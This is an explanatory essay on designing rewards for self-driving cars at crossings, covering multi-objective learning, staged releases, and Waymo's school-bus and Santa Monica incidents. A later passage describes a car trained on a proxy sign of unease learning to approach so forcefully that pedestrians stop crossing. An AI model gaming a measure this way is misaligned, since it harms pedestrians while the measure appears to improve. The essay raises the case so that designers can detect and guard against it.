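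Designers normally tune one reward until it works everywhere, but a change that fixes driving on one street often makes driving worse on another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) instead have designers write a separate reward for each street. A program then combines these rewards using the formula from inverse reward design, which treats each one as evidence about a common reward.

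Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid and 60 people who adjusted the movements of a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase. On average, participants took 51.4% less time than when they designed one reward for everything, and rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new situations. In follow-up experiments on the grid, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

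The method helped most when each situation contained three or four of the five relevant features. It saved time with five situations, but not significantly with three, seven or nine. A designer might therefore write one reward for a crossing at night, another for a crossing beside a school, and a third for a street with a blocked view, instead of testing every combination.

However, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired trajectory and asked them to write a reward that produced it. At a crossing, the designer doesn't know whether the desired trajectory brakes early or late. Their method makes it easier to turn a known preference into weights, but pedestrians still have to supply the preference. It also plans with the average of the combined belief, so it ignores the remaining uncertainty.

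### Training one car for many weights

If the designer changes w after ordinary training, the car needs retraining. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the program keeps the objectives separate and learns a policy that takes the weights as an input. For the crossing, it would store a pair of returns for each choice, one for time and one for the pedestrian's experience:

- braking at once: (−8, 0)
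- braking late: (−5.5, −1)

Multiplying the second number by w and adding the result to the first gives the usual return. With w = 1.8, late braking scores higher (−7.3 against −8). If new answers raise w to 3, early braking scores higher, and the same trained network can switch to it.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this to a simulated car that drives from camera images in dense traffic, and lets users set their preferences while the car is driving. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does something similar for trucks. Its network predicts a separate return for each objective, and a filter blocks unsafe actions regardless of the preference weights.

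This makes corrections easier but doesn't determine w. The designer also has to decide who may change the weights. Passengers should probably control only the terms that concern their own ride, because otherwise someone in a hurry could reduce the weight on pedestrians' fear to zero. The designer also has to run the sanity checks on every combination of weights that the car might use.

Separate objectives can still conflict. In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a car with a cyclist cutting in ahead and another vehicle following too closely. Braking helps meet one safety constraint but makes the other harder to meet. During training, the corrections for the two can cancel out, leaving a car that freezes or wavers. Lian and colleagues give more influence to whichever constraint is at greater risk of being violated at that moment, and report fewer collisions in simulation.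 At a crossing, the designer should check that a vehicle close behind doesn't cancel the car's response to a pedestrian.

### Releasing a change in stages

Simulation and test tracks can't show how people will react on their own street, so the designer should introduce a new reward on a few cars first. The fairest way to compare it with the old one is to assign the two versions to cars at random and run both at the same crossings at the same times of day. Otherwise, a version that starts on quiet streets will look better than it is.

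With a small release, the designer can detect only large effects. Suppose 2% of pedestrians step back from the current car, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 3% with the new version. An 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level requires about 3,800 encounters with each version. Collisions with pedestrians are too rare to compare in a trial of this size, so the designer needs other measures.

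The car's cameras can record signs of unease, such as hesitating, stepping back, starting to run or waving the car on, but all of these are ambiguous. Someone who waves the car on may distrust it or may just be polite, and someone who hesitates may be looking at a phone. Interviewers could stop a sample of people just after they cross, including some who showed no such signs, and ask how the approach felt. The designer could then estimate how often each sign goes with fear at that kind of crossing.

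Near-miss measures cover physical danger more directly. They include how hard the car had to brake and the time between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car reaching that point. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Cameras and near-miss measures leave out people who have stopped using a crossing because the cars frighten them. Surveys of residents can reach these people, and are more useful if the designer also surveys residents of similar streets without automated cars, both before and after the release.

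Complaints are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because few people complain and the number rises with the size of the fleet. In CBS News' *Dallas residents raise safety concerns as Waymo expands*, one resident described about five worrying incidents. In one, a Waymo failed to pull over for a fire engine and then drove at about 20 mph through a school zone that was not active. The school zone complaint is that the car drove too slowly, so a designer who only counted complaints might make the car drive even slower.

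### Waymo's cars near crossings and school buses

#### A more assertive style

By December 2025, Waymo had deliberately made its cars less hesitant. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a Waymo director saying the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". It also describes a man on a crosswalk who was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. He had preferred the cars when they strictly followed traffic laws.

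According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the company's reason was that robotaxis can disrupt traffic if they drive too passively. This is a real problem for passengers and the drivers behind. But time to collision would not capture the man's alarm, because he had already left the car's path. The draft reward would not capture it either, because its pedestrian term covers only the car's approach, not how it pulls away.

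#### A stopped car that drove on

School buses are the best-documented case. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo explained the fault in a recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was supposed to keep the car stopped while a bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

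These aims first clashed in this way after a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes calculated that a stopped car was in a bus's way, and the car drove on. The first known case came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update kept the aim of getting out of the way from overriding the need to stay stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

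The case shows that a car's behaviour can change while its reward function stays the same, because the reward depends on predictions. A designer therefore has to retest the reward after any change to the prediction software, even if the weights are unchanged.

The incidents continued after the update. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five in November after software updates. The district's letter was dated 20 November, so some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the district's bus cameras had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the December recall.

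At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Requesting help when uncertain is sensible, but the designer has to test the remote workers' answers as well as the car.

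Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo can therefore compare favourably with human drivers even though children still cannot rely on its cars to stay stopped.

NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the update. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the bus cameras are better evidence, because a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation.

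#### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Waymo's comparison covers what happened after the child appeared, but the regulator, NHTSA, is also asking about the moments before. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

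Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and √(17² − 6²) is 15.9. By this rough calculation, a car travelling about 1 mph slower, and braking equally hard from the same point, would have stopped just before contact. That doesn't make 16 mph a safe speed, because the next child might run out closer to the car. But it suggests that a reward should account for the possibility of hidden children before the car detects one.

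#### Restricting the car while engineers work on a fix

Austin's schools asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. The company declined, saying that its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo was more cautious about another fault, in which cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Restricting driving near schools in the same way would have meant fewer rides, but the later incidents suggest that it would have been worth it.

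### Why old answers and good measures stop working

Pedestrians get used to the cars and may learn to step out sooner if the cars yield reliably, so their answers about one version of the cars may not apply to the next. The man on the crosswalk was startled partly because he expected the older, more careful style. Someone whose first encounters were with the assertive cars might find the same acceleration normal.

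The designer can allow for this by gradually moving an old belief back towards ignorance. Suppose the belief in w = 5 was 20% when the answers were new, and complete ignorance would be 50%. The expected-value rule favours early braking once that belief passes 37.5%, because the average weight is then above 2.5. The belief reaches 37.5% when the old answers have about 42% of the influence and ignorance has 58%. The car therefore becomes more cautious as the evidence ages, unless someone collects new answers. Interviewing some of the same people again, along with newcomers, would help separate adaptation from a change in who uses the street.

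A sign of unease, such as stepping back, may track fear well until the designer puts it into the reward. Training then favours any behaviour that makes the sign less frequent, whether or not it reduces fear. Suppose 60 of every 100 pedestrians start to cross in front of the present car, and 6 of them step back. A new version, trained to avoid step-backs, approaches so forcefully that only 20 start to cross and 1 steps back. The share of all pedestrians who step back falls from 6% to 1%, but two-thirds of the people who would have crossed now stay on the kerb.

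Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a similar problem with two sensors. Both identified the target correctly in training, but in the test some squares registered as the target on only one of them. A robot that followed the written reward literally could go to those squares. With inverse reward design, the robot treated either sensor as possibly the one that mattered, and cautious planning then led it to a target that both sensors recognised.

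For the crossing, the designer could require several signs to improve at once, such as fewer step-backs without longer waits. Keeping at least one measure, such as the residents' survey, out of training would also help. If the signs used in training improve and the survey doesn't, the car has probably learned to change the signs without making people feel safer.

### Evidence that should change the reward

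Before releasing the car, the designer should write down what would trigger a change. One confirmed breach of a fixed rule, such as yielding to a person on the crossing, is enough to start looking for the cause. The designer should then correct the rule, the order of priorities or the prediction software, and restrict where the car drives until new data show that the correction works. The designer should not respond by adjusting w, because no saving in time should offset such a breach.

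If pedestrians step back more often or near misses increase at some crossings during a staged release, the designer has reason to restore the old version there. The increase does not show what the right weight is, so the designer should then collect new comparisons or ratings at those crossings. A cluster of complaints justifies reviewing recordings and interviewing people, but complaints alone are not enough reason to change the reward. If one group, such as older pedestrians, reacts much worse than the rest, the designer should tighten the limit on threatening approaches instead of slightly raising the average weight.

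New evidence about w matters when it changes the decision, which in the example happens when the belief in w = 5 rises from 20% to above 37.5%. With β = 1, a single answer in favour of early braking would raise it to 56%. A real designer should not change a fleet because of one person's answer, and would need enough answers to be confident that the belief would stay above 37.5% if β were lower or the sample slightly different.

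It also makes sense to require more evidence for removing caution than for adding it. Braking early by mistake loses the equivalent of 1.5 seconds at each crossing. Braking late by mistake loses the equivalent of 2.5 seconds, and that loss falls mostly on people who did not choose the ride. The designer could switch to early braking when the probability assigned to w = 5 rises above 37.5% and return to late braking only if it falls below 20%. The gap would also keep the fleet from switching back and forth every few months while pedestrians are learning what the cars will do.
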